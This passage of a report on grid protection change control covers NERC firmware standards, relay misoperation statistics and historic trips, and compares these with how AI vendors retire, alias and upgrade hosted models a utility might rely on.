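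Good release notes also help only if someone at the utility reads them. NERC's *Lockout Relay Component Failure Causes Misoperation* (2020) concerns a faulty component, but its advice applies equally to firmware. NERC recommends that utilities log every manufacturer's advisory, decide what it requires and track the work until it is finished. It also recommends that they review old advisories and ask manufacturers whether any are missing. NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded* (2018) describes a utility whose control-centre firewalls failed because of a limit in their firmware. The utility rebooted them on a schedule until it could install a corrected release. It now reviews technical bulletins with the same priority as security bulletins, which suggests that it used to give the technical ones lower priority.

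### What NERC's cybersecurity rules require

CIP-010-4 is NERC's standard for managing changes to grid computers and digital devices. Its requirements depend on how much harm the loss or misuse of a system could cause. Large control centres are generally high impact, and major substations, such as those at 500 kV, are medium impact. The standard's rules on firmware changes do not apply to low-impact systems, which usually include relays on ordinary 138 kV lines like Utility A's.

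| Part of CIP-010-4 | Duty | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| R1, part 1.1 | Record a baseline | High and medium impact |
| R1, part 1.2 | Authorise and document each change from the baseline | High and medium impact |
| R1, part 1.3 | Update the baseline within 30 calendar days of completing the change | High and medium impact |
| R1, part 1.4 | Identify the security controls that the change could affect, then verify that they still work | High and medium impact |
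| R1, part 1.5 | Test the change before it goes into production | High impact |
| R1, part 1.6 | Verify the source and integrity of the software before installing it | High and medium impact |
| R2 | Check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 calendar days | High impact |

When a manufacturer issues new firmware for a relay at a 500 kV substation, the utility already has a cybersecurity baseline for that relay. The baseline lists the firmware version, any commercial, open-source or custom software, the open network ports and the security patches applied. It does not include protection settings, so the utility keeps a separate record of the relay for coordination. A firmware update can make both records out of date.

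An authorized person approves the change. The utility then checks that the firmware came from the manufacturer and was not altered in transit. NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity* gives these two aims for this step. A common method is to compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes even slightly. If the hash of the downloaded file matches the one the manufacturer published, the utility has the file the manufacturer released. In *Supply Chain Considerations*, Barragan links the attention regulators are giving this subject in 2026 to concern about malicious software. The check cannot detect accidental errors in the manufacturer's code, and the rule requires it only when the software's source provides a way to do it.

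The utility also works out which security controls the update might affect. New firmware could reopen a network port that the utility had closed, or turn off the logging of failed logins. After the installation, a technician checks those controls and records the results. The utility has 30 days to enter the new version in the baseline.

Under CIP-010-4, a utility must first test any change to a high-impact system, such as one in a large control centre. It can do this in a test environment that models the baseline, or in production in a way that limits any harm. If it uses a test environment, it must document how that environment differs from production. A relay in a substation is medium impact at most, so these requirements don't apply to it. The utility may install new firmware on a 500 kV relay without testing it first, and does not have to check every 35 days whether someone has changed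 the firmware.

A companion standard, CIP-007, adds a requirement to assess security patches. A release that only corrects a tripping error is not a security patch, so the requirement would not normally apply to it.

None of these checks shows whether the relay still protects the line. CIP-010-4 is meant to prevent security compromises that could lead to misoperations, but its tests cover ports, passwords, logs and malware defences. The faulty release that reads the current 20% too low would pass all of them. Utilities do test protection functions after an upgrade, but only as a matter of engineering practice, and the quality of those tests varies between utilities.

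### The successor standard, CIP-010-5

CIP-010-5 keeps this emphasis on security but drops the fixed baseline. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, the final rule of March 19, 2026, approved it along with ten other standards, mainly to let utilities use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. Software can create, move and delete these machines within minutes, so a baseline tied to particular servers is hard to keep current.

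NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires a utility to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of a security control, and lets the utility define which changes those are. It drops the list of baseline items and the requirement to update the baseline within 30 days. Firmware updates remain among the examples of changes that may need authorisation, and the utility must still verify the software's source and integrity. Testing before production and monitoring every 35 days still apply to high-impact systems but not to substation relays. A utility may also authorise a system to make changes automatically. Keeping a list of firmware versions would still be sensible, because an engineer needs one to tell which relays a manufacturer's advisory covers.

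FERC approved the package but had concerns about devices that cannot meet a requirement. NERC's example is a "black box" device that runs on firmware and has few configuration options. A utility could decide on its own to exempt such a device from some requirements and use an equally effective alternative, without reporting it. FERC ordered NERC to write criteria for these exceptions, make utilities report them and send FERC an annual summary.

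CIP-010-4 remains in force for now. FERC's order took effect on May 26, 2026, and the new standards take effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months later, which is July 1, 2028. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) and, for Ontario, IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) give the same date. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1, 2028, but that is less than 24 months after the order took effect. Utilities can adopt the new standards early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, starting in November 2026.

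### A flaw in ten-year-old firmware

On March 29, 2021, a relay in Victoria, Australia, tripped a healthy 220 kV line. The Australian Energy Market Operator's report *Trip and reclose of Mount Beauty to Dederang 220 kV Lines* (2021) traces the error to the way the relay's firmware handled current on a neighbouring line.

Two lines run in parallel between Mount Beauty and Dederang. When a short circuit sends current into the earth, the magnetic field of one line disturbs measurements on the other, and a distance relay usually fails to detect faults as far along its line as it should. The Siemens relays on these lines had a function that corrected for this by including the parallel line's earth current in the calculation. The correction helps when the fault is on the relay's own line, but when the fault is on the parallel line, it makes the relay detect faults much too far away.

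A setting was supposed to prevent this by letting the relay apply the correction only if the earth current on its own line exceeded 75% of the earth current on the parallel line. That evening, a fault on line 2 also caused a high earth current on line 1. The relay on line 1 applied the correction, located the fault on its own line, in the zone where it trips immediately, and opened the breaker. It also sent a trip signal to the far end.

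Both lines reclosed within five seconds, and no customer lost power. The line had two independent protection systems. This redundancy helps when one system fails to trip, but it could not prevent the false trip, because either system can open the breaker alone.

The manufacturer told AusNet, the lines' owner, that its newest firmware calculated the earth current differently and did not have the problem. AusNet could not install it because the relays' hardware, about ten years old, did not support that version. On the manufacturer's advice, AusNet turned the correction off in the settings instead. Because an engineer had chosen the relays' zones when the correction was active, AusNet also reviewed them and found they were still suitable.

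Meanwhile, AEMO treated the simultaneous loss of both lines as a realistic possibility and applied limits that could reduce generation in Victoria to keep other lines from overloading. It lifted the limits on August 13, four and a half months after the trip, once AusNet had changed and tested the relays and confirmed the zone review. AusNet had no other relays of this type with the function turned on, so it changed no others.

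Some firmware faults corrupt a relay's records without causing a trip. Schneider Electric's *MICOM P442 / P444 "Any start" output signal chatter* describes a line relay that kept signalling the start of a fault after the line had returned to normal. The false signals filled the event log and overwrote important entries, and the relay also recorded wrong values for real faults. A utility with the faulty version might see its breakers open correctly but lack the evidence to explain why. A later firmware release fixed the problem.

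### Ignoring, testing or adopting a new release

A utility that receives a new release can ignore it, test it on a bench and then install it, or install it on every relay of the same type. Ignoring it is often reasonable. If the release corrects a function the utility does not use, the upgrade brings little benefit, while the new code may contain new flaws and the installation can go wrong. GE Vernova warns that one upgrade may reset a relay's settings to factory defaults, so the technician must save the settings first and reload them afterwards. A relay returned to service with factory settings could be far more dangerous than one with the original bug.

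The longer a utility ignores firmware releases, the harder updating becomes. AusNet's case shows that by the time a utility needs a correction, its hardware may be too old to accept it. An engineer who skips five releases must also study those five sets of changes when the sixth becomes necessary.

To bench-test new firmware, a technician loads it on a spare relay of the same model, with the settings the utility uses in the field. The technician then injects currents and voltages from simulated or recorded faults and compares the trip times with the old version's. The choice of test cases matters more than their number. The relay at Dederang would have passed a test that simulated faults only on its own line, because the correction worked properly for those faults. Only a test with a fault on the parallel line and enough earth current on both lines could have revealed the flaw.

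Field trials are a weak substitute for well-chosen bench tests. Suppose a new release misoperates in one fault out of 100, and the utility first installs it on five relays that each see two faults a year. The chance of at least one misoperation in the first year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If the utility then upgrades 200 similar relays, it should expect about four misoperations in the following year. The trial is still worthwhile because it can reveal problems with installation, communications or alarms that appear in ordinary service.

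Upgrading the fleet makes most sense when the utility knows that the old version is faulty. AEMO's *Power System Operating Incident Report* (2013) describes a 330 kV line in New South Wales that opened at only one end on October 28, 2013. TransGrid, the owner, closed the breaker eight minutes later and traced the incident to a firmware problem in a relay. It upgraded that relay in November and later upgraded a fleet of similar ones. AEMO does not describe the flaw or any tests of the new version, so the report shows that TransGrid upgraded one relay before the rest but gives little indication of how carefully it checked the release. The report's summary codes the primary cause as unknown, even though its conclusion blames firmware, so a count of firmware faults based on such codes would miss this incident.

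If 200 relays run the same firmware version, a flaw in it can cause the same mistake at every substation where the conditions that trigger it arise. Many utilities therefore buy the two protection systems on an important line from different manufacturers. This makes it less likely that one flaw will stop both from tripping, but the utility then has to read two sets of advisories and test two kinds of firmware.

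### What a utility can apply to AI models

Much of this practice would work for an AI model. A utility can insist on an exact version name, ask the vendor what changed, and keep a test bench of recorded grid conditions for comparing the old and new versions. It can also avoid the gap in CIP-010-4 by testing whether the model still does its job, in addition to checking ports and passwords.

Release notes are likely to be less useful for AI models than for firmware. GE Vernova can tell a utility to disregard a fix to motor protection because that code is separate from the functions the utility uses. Further training can change billions of a model's weights at once, so an update that makes the model better at writing software might also change how it reads a list of line outages. A vendor can report what it intended to improve and what it measured, but it can rarely promise that nothing else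 has changed.

A model used over the internet is also harder to verify than relay firmware. A relay owner has the firmware file and can calculate its hash, but a utility using the model receives only its answers and must trust the vendor's word about which weights and serving software produced them.

When a vendor retires a hosted model, the utility also loses the option of staying with the old version, which stops working on the vendor's date whether or not the utility has finished testing its replacement. Relay firmware is stored in the utility's own relays, so the utility can keep running an old version. GE Vernova first released its 5.80 relay firmware in 2010 and was still issuing an update to that line in October 2021, but a utility that ignored every update could have kept the 2010 version running throughout. AusNet's relays stayed on their old firmware during the four months its engineers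 needed to work out a safe change.

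## How often grid change control fails, and why

Utilities that follow these procedures still put wrong settings into service. The most detailed recent count is in the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees reliability in the Western Interconnection, the grid of western North America. The misoperation rate there was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years, but incorrect settings caused 88 of that year's 214 misoperations (41%), 60% more than in 2023. Including errors in logic and design brings the number to 104, up 48.6% from 2023. All 104 involved microprocessor relays, the digital type that utilities now install almost everywhere.

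### What the misoperation rate measures

The rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of protection system operations. The table gives the western counts and rates, and the approximate number of operations they imply.

| Year | Misoperations | Rate | Operations (approximate) | Misoperations from incorrect settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 204 | 4.72% | 4,320 | 62 |
| 2021 | 227 | 5.17% | 4,390 | 76 |
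| 2022 | 207 | 5.08% | 4,070 | 73 |
| 2023 | 196 | 4.74% | 4,140 | 55 |
| 2024 | 214 | 4.55% | 4,700 | 88 |

The misoperation rate was lowest in 2024, although that year had the second-highest number of misoperations. Misoperations rose by 9% from 2023 to 2024, but operations rose by about 14%, so the rate fell. The rate also fell within 2025 while the number of misoperations rose. WECC counted 37 misoperations in the first quarter, a rate of 4.7%, and 41 in the third. It reported a third-quarter rate of 3.4%, the lowest it had seen, and attributed this to an unusually high number of operations.

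Dividing misoperations by total operations makes some sense, because a stormy year gives relays more chances to make a mistake. It works less well for misoperations unrelated to storms. Of the 30 misoperations that western utilities blamed on failed relays in 2024, 25 happened with no fault on the grid. Extra lightning adds correct operations without adding many misoperations of this kind, so the rate can fall even if the relays are no more reliable.

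The rate also gives every misoperation the same weight. Of the 104 misoperations from settings, logic and design errors, 95 were unnecessary trips. Another eight were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, which are generally more harmful because the fault current keeps flowing through expensive equipment until relays farther away clear it. WECC attributes the imbalance to engineers' general preference for dependability over security. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports six failures to trip or slow trips during faults in the last quarter of 2025, more than in a typical quarter. The dashboard still showed green for misoperations because the overall rate was a favourable 4.3%.

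NERC introduced an impact score in 2024 to fill this gap. It runs from 0.3034 to 1 and combines the voltage, equipment type, cause and kind of misoperation. In the highest-scoring western case from 2020 to 2024, which scored 0.87, a relay with an incorrect setting was slow to trip for a fault on a 345 kV transformer breaker. The score is better for ranking events than for measuring the harm they did, because it relies on generalisations, such as treating the loss of 500 kV equipment as worse than the loss of 230 kV equipment.

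The rate's most serious limitation for judging change control is that it doesn't measure how many changes utilities made or what share of them went wrong. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, lists the fields in NERC's misoperation database. They include the equipment, the cause and the relay technology, but not the number of settings a utility changed or the date of the last change to the relay that misoperated. If western utilities had made 2,000 changes in 2024 and all 88 errors had come from them, 4.4% of the changes would have gone wrong. With 20,000 changes, the share would have been 0.44%.

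Even that calculation would be too simple, because a wrong setting causes a misoperation only under certain grid conditions. If a relay is too sensitive to faults on the next line, ten years may pass before such a fault occurs. The 88 misoperations therefore reflect only the wrong settings that grid conditions exposed that year, some of which may have been in place for a long time.

The 60% rise could mean that utilities changed more settings, that they made more errors per change, or that more faults exposed old errors. The last explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the rise. If misoperations from incorrect settings had increased at the same rate as operations, there would have been about 63 in 2024 instead of 88. The 60% figure also exaggerates the change, because 2023 was an unusually good year. Compared with the average of the previous four years, the rise is 32%.

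### Other regions and later reports

Incorrect settings are a smaller problem in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states than in the West. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in the region, counted 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations in 2024, a rate of 7.22%. Relay failures caused 29 of them and incorrect settings caused 23. Incorrect settings therefore led to a misoperation in about 1.2% of the region's operations, compared with 1.9% in the West, even though the region's overall misoperation rate is much higher. Overall rates can mislead a utility that wants to know how well engineers choose settings.

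A small number of operations can also inflate a rate. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) gives rates between roughly 12% and 30% for 500 kV and 765 kV equipment, which ReliabilityFirst does not consider a large concern because the number of misoperations is low. That reasoning is statistically sound, but a wrong trip at those voltages can do more damage than one at lower voltages. The region's worst score in 2024 was 0.94, for a protection system that failed to trip a generator connected at 345 kV during a fault.

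The Midwest's misoperation rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected a similar rate for 2025. The region's reliability organisation concentrated on the companies responsible for about 80% of its misoperations. It also spent part of the year correcting inconsistent reports, which is a reason for caution about all of these causes. Utilities classify their own misoperations, and according to ReliabilityFirst, they often don't correct a report after its reviewers comment on it, or forget to update it once they find the root cause.

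Sticht analysed reports from across the continent for 2016 to 2020. Unnecessary trips made up 95.5% of misoperations, and incorrect settings were the leading cause, at 23%. The West's 41% for this cause in 2024 is high by historical standards, but incorrect settings were already a leading cause years earlier.

More recent evidence is incomplete. NERC published its *2026 State of Reliability* report on June 24, but the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of it does not mention misoperations. WECC's annual report on 2025 had not appeared by early October 2026. Its dashboards for the first, third and fourth quarters of 2025 attribute 50 of 131 misoperations (38%) to incorrect settings, so the problem continued after 2024.

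A NERC working group is preparing its first annual report, which will focus on incorrect settings and relay failures, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026). The report will analyze 2025 in detail and show trends from 2020, and the group planned to publish it by the end of 2026. It is meant to help protection engineers understand individual events, which the published rates do not explain.

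### How a wrong setting gets through

In NERC's database, "incorrect settings" means errors in the settings an engineer issued. If a technician leaves the wrong settings in a relay, that is classed separately as an "as-left" error. Western utilities reported 17 as-left errors in 2024, most of them in the wiring. Wrong settings left in a relay cause an average of only about two misoperations a year.

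Utilities are apparently much better at loading the approved file than at making sure the file is right. Comparing a relay with its baseline reveals unauthorised changes, but in most of the 88 cases it would have found no difference, because the engineer's mistake was in the baseline too.

The mistakes vary. WECC classified only 11 of the 104 settings, logic and design errors as coordination errors, although some of the 31 errors in distance and overcurrent functions may also have involved coordination. Differential protection accounted for 22, the largest category covering a single type of protection. Because a transformer changes the voltage, the currents entering and leaving it differ even when it is healthy, and the engineer has to enter a correction in the relay. Switching a transformer on also causes a surge of current that flows in but not out. The relay can detect this surge from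 its distorted waveform, but if the engineer sets the detection threshold wrongly, the relay trips a healthy transformer.

The exchange with neighbours that PRC-027-1 requires would probably not catch an error like this, because the error concerns a single piece of equipment. Nor would the periodic restudy, which leaves out differential relays. The utility has to rely on testing and internal review.

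WECC suggests two possible reasons for the increase in incorrect settings, but tests neither. New microprocessor relays have unfamiliar configuration procedures, and less experienced engineers are replacing experienced ones who leave. Both reasons are plausible, and the second matches what happened at the water district in southern California, which lost knowledge when its staff retired.

All 104 errors were on microprocessor relays, but these are now the most common kind and almost all new installations use them, so the count does not prove that they are harder to set. Sticht's continental data give a better indication. Microprocessor relays account for 91% of misoperations from incorrect settings, but only 52% of those from relay failures. Part of the difference must come from old relays wearing out. The rest is consistent with microprocessor relays having far more settings to get wrong.

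Wernette reports in *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations* that compressed construction schedules can also contribute to misoperations when utilities do not fully test a protection scheme before using it. The Midwestern white papers update work from 2016 and 2017, and their overall conclusions have hardly changed.

WECC recommends that utilities write down what engineers should check before they issue settings, including the accuracy of the network model, and have a process for reviewing both new and existing settings. It also recommends that new engineers work with mentors and take part in testing. Standard templates reduce the number of values that someone has to enter by hand, but an error in a template will reach every relay that uses it.

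For schemes in which relays at both ends of a line communicate, WECC recommends that technicians at the two substations use satellite clocks to inject simulated fault currents at the same instant, to check whether the whole scheme works. For critical lines, WECC recommends connecting the relay to a real-time simulation of the network, which responds when the relay trips. The test relay needs the same firmware version as the one in the field, or the result may not apply.

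Other recommendations cover the technician's visit. The technician should compare the settings before and after maintenance, and the settings engineer should review any difference from the issued file. If a test requires temporary settings, an alarm should stay on until the technician restores the proper ones. These precautions are sensible, but judging by the figures, utilities would probably gain more from better checks on the issued settings.

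### The relay at the Sir Adam Beck station

A setting can also become wrong without being changed. On November 9, 1965, a relay opened a healthy 230 kV line at the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric station in Ontario, near Niagara Falls. About 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power, some for up to 13 hours. The Federal Power Commission, then the US regulator, traced the start of the blackout to the relay's setting, as Sticht recounts.

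Five parallel lines carried power north from the station, each with a primary relay and a backup relay, according to Hackaday's *The Great Northeast Blackout Of 1965* (2025). Ontario's utility had installed the relays in 1951. In 1956 the protection failed to detect a fault on a line and the breaker did not open, which nearly caused a catastrophe. In 1963 the utility changed the backup relays to trip at about 375 MW, which was then well above the load it expected the lines to carry.

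The consulting firm A.D. Little (1977) adds that 375 MW was well below what the line could carry, and that the utility chose it to coordinate the relay with other protection. A backup relay has to detect distant faults, whose current may be only slightly larger than that of a heavy load. Making the relay more sensitive helps it detect those faults but leaves less room for the load to grow before the relay trips. When the utility corrected a relay that had missed a fault, it made an unnecessary trip more likely.

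The load then grew. According to A.D. Little, just before the blackout the station was generating 1,335 MW and another 500 MW was flowing in from New York. If all of this power went north in equal shares, each of the five lines carried about 367 MW, only 8 MW below the relay setting. The true figure would be lower if some of the power stayed near Niagara, but the margin was clearly small. A slight increase was enough to trip the first relay. The other four lines would then have carried about 459 MW each, far above their own relay settings, and they opened too.

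The setting had been in place for only about two years, and the relay tripped at the load the engineers had chosen. Checking the relay against its approved record would have found nothing wrong. Someone needed to compare the setting with the line's growing load.

Today's periodic restudy might not have prevented this failure. Two years is well within the six-year limit, and the 15% trigger applies to fault current, which can stay almost constant while the load grows. A separate NERC standard, PRC-023, addresses this problem. It generally bases the setting on what a line can carry instead of what its owner expects it to carry, so the owner does not need to forecast the load correctly but still has to act if the line's rating changes.

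A similar weakness helped spread the blackout of August 14, 2003, which affected about 50 million people. Heavy load and low voltage reduce the impedance that a backup distance relay calculates, much as a distant fault does, so relays opened lines that had no fault. The investigators called for better use of these backup functions on high-voltage lines.

An AI model whose weights never change could fail in the same way if a new line or power plant made its capacitor-switching proposals unsafe. Keeping the same version avoids the risks of an update, but the model still needs to be restudied when the grid changes.

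### Whether misoperations would be more frequent without review

Misoperation rates would probably be higher without change control, but there is little evidence of how many errors the process prevents. In the factory example, Utility B's objection to Utility A's slower relay prevented a possible misoperation, and no database would record that success.

In ReliabilityFirst's region, misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and the rate fell from above 11% to 7.22%. WECC describes a decade-long decline in the West and credits its joint work with the industry. But every region did such work, so there is no region without it for comparison. Utilities also replaced old equipment during those years, and ReliabilityFirst suggests that updates to old protection designs may have reduced human errors.

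ReliabilityFirst also believes that its quarterly peer reviews, in which engineers from different companies examine past misoperations, have helped. These reviews may well prevent repeat mistakes, but that is evidence for learning from failures more than for reviewing settings before they go into service.

Comparing misoperations before and after PRC-027-1 took effect in April 2021 gives a rough test of the standard. Incorrect settings caused 62 misoperations in the West in 2020 and an average of 72 a year from 2022 to 2024, so there is no visible improvement so far. This is weak evidence against the standard, because many utilities already reviewed their settings before 2021, many relays still have settings from before the standard took effect, and it does not cover every kind of setting error.

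Utilities could use their own records to better estimate how often review fails by counting the errors that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers correct 80 errors in 1,000 proposed settings, and another 10 errors later cause misoperations. The reviewers caught 80 of the 90 known errors, or 89%. The true share would be lower if the settings contained other errors that no fault had yet exposed. A utility could reduce that uncertainty by planting known errors in practice calculations and counting how many its reviewers find.

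NERC could also collect more useful data by requiring utilities to report when they last changed and last reviewed a setting. It could then distinguish recent mistakes from settings that had become wrong as the grid changed. Ndusorouwa reports that the working group expects to revise the misoperation reporting form, possibly with new fields, and is considering introducing it in early 2028.

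## What model vendors change, how often and with what notice

A hosted AI model can go wrong because the grid has changed, as the relay setting at Sir Adam Beck did, or because the vendor has changed the model. The utility reaches the model only through the vendor's API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers.

| What the vendor does | What happens to the utility's requests | How the utility finds out |
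|---|---|---|
| Retires a dated version | They fail | A published date, then an error |
| Moves an alias | A different version answers them | Sometimes a release note, never an error |
| Upgrades or reroutes users of a retired version | A successor answers them | A published schedule, but no error |
| Alters its serving software | The same weights may give different answers | Usually only from the answers |
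| Changes safeguards or reasoning time | The model may refuse more often or answer differently | Refusals are obvious, worse answers are not |
| Removes a request parameter | They fail until the utility edits them | An error |
| Retires the base of a fine-tuned model | They fail | A published date, then an error |

In the capacitor example, an error is the least dangerous of these outcomes because the operator notices at once that there is no proposal and decides which banks to switch. If a different version answers the request, the operator still gets a proposal in the usual format and has no reason to suspect a change.

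A change to the safeguards could be easy to notice. If the vendor tightened a filter against attacks on infrastructure and it started to block requests that mention opening breakers, the utility would see the refusals within minutes. If the vendor instead shortened the time the model spends reasoning before it answers, the proposals would keep arriving but might be slightly worse. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company tunes thinking time separately for each model in ChatGPT and expects to keep adjusting it.

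### Notice periods and lifetimes

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released Claude model. Anthropic announces the date online and emails customers using the model through its own API. Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company have to check which dates apply to them.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the minimum notice for retiring a model according to its class. Generally available models get at least six months, and specialised variants, such as those for coding or "deep research", get at least three. Preview models can get much less, such as two weeks. OpenAI may retire any model sooner if safety or compliance concerns require it.

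Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud, sets a retirement date when it launches a model, normally 18 months later. After 12 months it stops selling the model to new customers. It emails existing customers at least 60 days before retirement and grants no extensions, but it can retire a model earlier if it finds a security or compliance problem.

| Version and seller | Released | Retirement | Days on sale | Notice |
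|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 365 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 427 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | Nov 24, 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 (due) | 424 | 60 days |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 (due) | 491 | 183 days |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | Apr 14, 2025 | Jan 14, 2027 (due) | 640 | 92 days |
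| GPT-4o (August 2024 version), OpenAI | Aug 6, 2024 | Jan 14, 2027 (due) | 891 | 92 days |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | Aug 7, 2025 | Feb 6, 2027 (due) | 548 | Date set at launch |
| GPT-5.5, Microsoft | Apr 24, 2026 | Apr 23, 2027 (due) | 364 | Date set at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google Cloud | Jun 17, 2025 | Not before Oct 16, 2026 | At least 486 | Earliest date published |

The Gemini dates come from Google Cloud's *Model versions*. The table counts from the day a version went on sale, which can differ from the date in its name. The full name of Claude Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, for example, but Anthropic released it on November 24.

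Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted almost two and a half years, and GPT-5 will have lasted about 16 months. Microsoft still describes 18 months as its standard, but its June 2026 schedule listed only about 12 months for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have an average lifetime of 427 days. The six-year restudy interval for relay settings would span about five such lifetimes, so if a utility restudied its AI model on that schedule, the version it last studied would have been gone for years by each restudy. The utility would have to time its restudies to the vendor's schedule instead.

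The notice periods are also short by the grid's standards. The four months allowed for reviewing a remedial action scheme are twice Anthropic's minimum notice. If a utility began a four-month review of a new model version on the day Anthropic announced the old version's retirement, the old version would stop working halfway through the review.

A utility can start preparing before a model's retirement is announced. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually one year after release. Claude Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, went on sale on September 22, 2026, two months before Anthropic gave notice for Opus 4.5. A utility that started testing it that day had four months before the older model's retirement. Models can also stay available past their earliest retirement date. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on October 15, 2026, and was still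 active in early December.

The recommended replacement can change after a utility starts testing it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire GPT-5. It recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor in August and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. By the start of December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A utility that had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 could still move to it, but that version would be closer to retirement than the newer ones.

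Microsoft names a model's official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, reasoning that an earlier choice might no longer be the best model when customers have to move. This makes sense for customers who want the most capable model, but a utility would often prefer a slightly weaker one that it has had time to study.

### Different dates for the same version

A model's retirement date depends on the seller as well as the version. GPT-5 is due to last 57 days longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI, but Microsoft's June schedule set GPT-4.1's retirement for October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, 25 days' notice that GPT-4.1 would be removed on June 1. A utility that buys a product with a built-in model therefore depends on the product maker's dates too.

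Vendors' pages sometimes conflict on when a model will be retired. Anthropic applies its retirement dates to Claude models sold through Microsoft Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models, and it retired Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026. Microsoft's June schedule listed October 19 for that model. A customer reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, that one Google service listed no shutdown date for the model and another listed October 20, 2026. The customer could not tell whether Google had two policies or had made a mistake.

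OpenAI's notices also contain errors. A thread on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, reproduces an April 2026 email announcing about 30 shutdowns, followed by a correction that one of the models was not being retired. A user pointed out that another model on the list had stopped working a month earlier.

Software can read some of these dates directly. OpenAI's API reports a shutdown date for each model that has one, and Microsoft has a similar service. Microsoft's API uses "Deprecated" for a model that has been switched off, whereas its documentation uses the word for a model that still works for existing customers. An alarm triggered by the API's "Deprecated" status would therefore go off only after the proposals had stopped.

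### Three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions from the API on January 14, 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the six months it promises for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period.

OpenAI's policy permits a faster timeline for safety or compliance concerns, but OpenAI has cited neither here. Three months' notice would be enough for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding, but these are ordinary models. The policy also makes no exception for older models, though OpenAI may have thought that customers had had long enough to leave models from 2024 and early 2025. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came without the required notice.

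OpenAI has also changed its notice policy. In August 2026, the three-month notice period covered only specialised variants. By November it also covered image generation models, and on November 10 OpenAI gave three months' notice for an image model it had released in April. The older image models whose retirement it announced in June got six months. Capacitor switching does not need an image model, but OpenAI could shorten the notice for any class of model. A utility that needs six months to study a successor should have that period written into its contract, since a vendor can revise a published policy.

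Notice is shortest in ChatGPT, which a utility's staff might use at their desks. OpenAI retires models there separately from those in the API. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the app without a transition period, then restored GPT-4o for a while.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, about two weeks later. It removed GPT-5.1 on March 11, four months after releasing it, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Both models remained available through the API, so control-room software that called them that way kept working. But an engineer who had used ChatGPT to check a switching plan could no longer repeat the check there with the same model.

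### Aliases, automatic upgrades and rerouting

The name gpt-5 is an alias for the version dated August 7, 2025, and OpenAI will shut down both together. Anthropic's model names since Claude Opus 4.6 contain no date, so a customer cannot tell from the name alone whether it refers to a fixed version or an alias.

Announcements can be ambiguous about aliases too. OpenAI's October 2026 notice listed the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not the shorter names that, according to Digital Matters, most plugins use. OpenAI could in principle point those names at other models in January, but Digital Matters advises customers to assume the names will stop working. *Deprecation notice* describes an earlier email from OpenAI, sent in April, that listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the version behind it.

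Microsoft gives each standard deployment a setting that controls version upgrades. The customer can accept a new version as soon as Microsoft makes it the default, accept one only when the current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If the customer refuses, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. A utility that lets a model switch equipment on or off should refuse automatic upgrades, because losing the model is easier to handle than running one that nobody has studied.

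An automatic upgrade can replace a model with a much newer one. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments, which keep processing within one region, from two 2024 versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. It had not offered GPT-5.1 as a standard deployment anywhere before then, so customers could test it in advance only through other deployment types, such as the global one, which may send a request to any region. Customers who pay for reserved capacity do not get automatic upgrades and have to migrate their deployments themselves.

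The overlap is shorter in Microsoft's US government cloud, which a city-owned or federal utility might use. Microsoft promises customers there at least 30 days to run both the old model and its replacement, and postpones the retirement if necessary. Customers can try the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days before retirement, but a utility whose rules keep grid data in the government cloud could test it there only with made-up or declassified cases. If the replacement is not available in the same region and deployment type, Microsoft does not upgrade the deployment.

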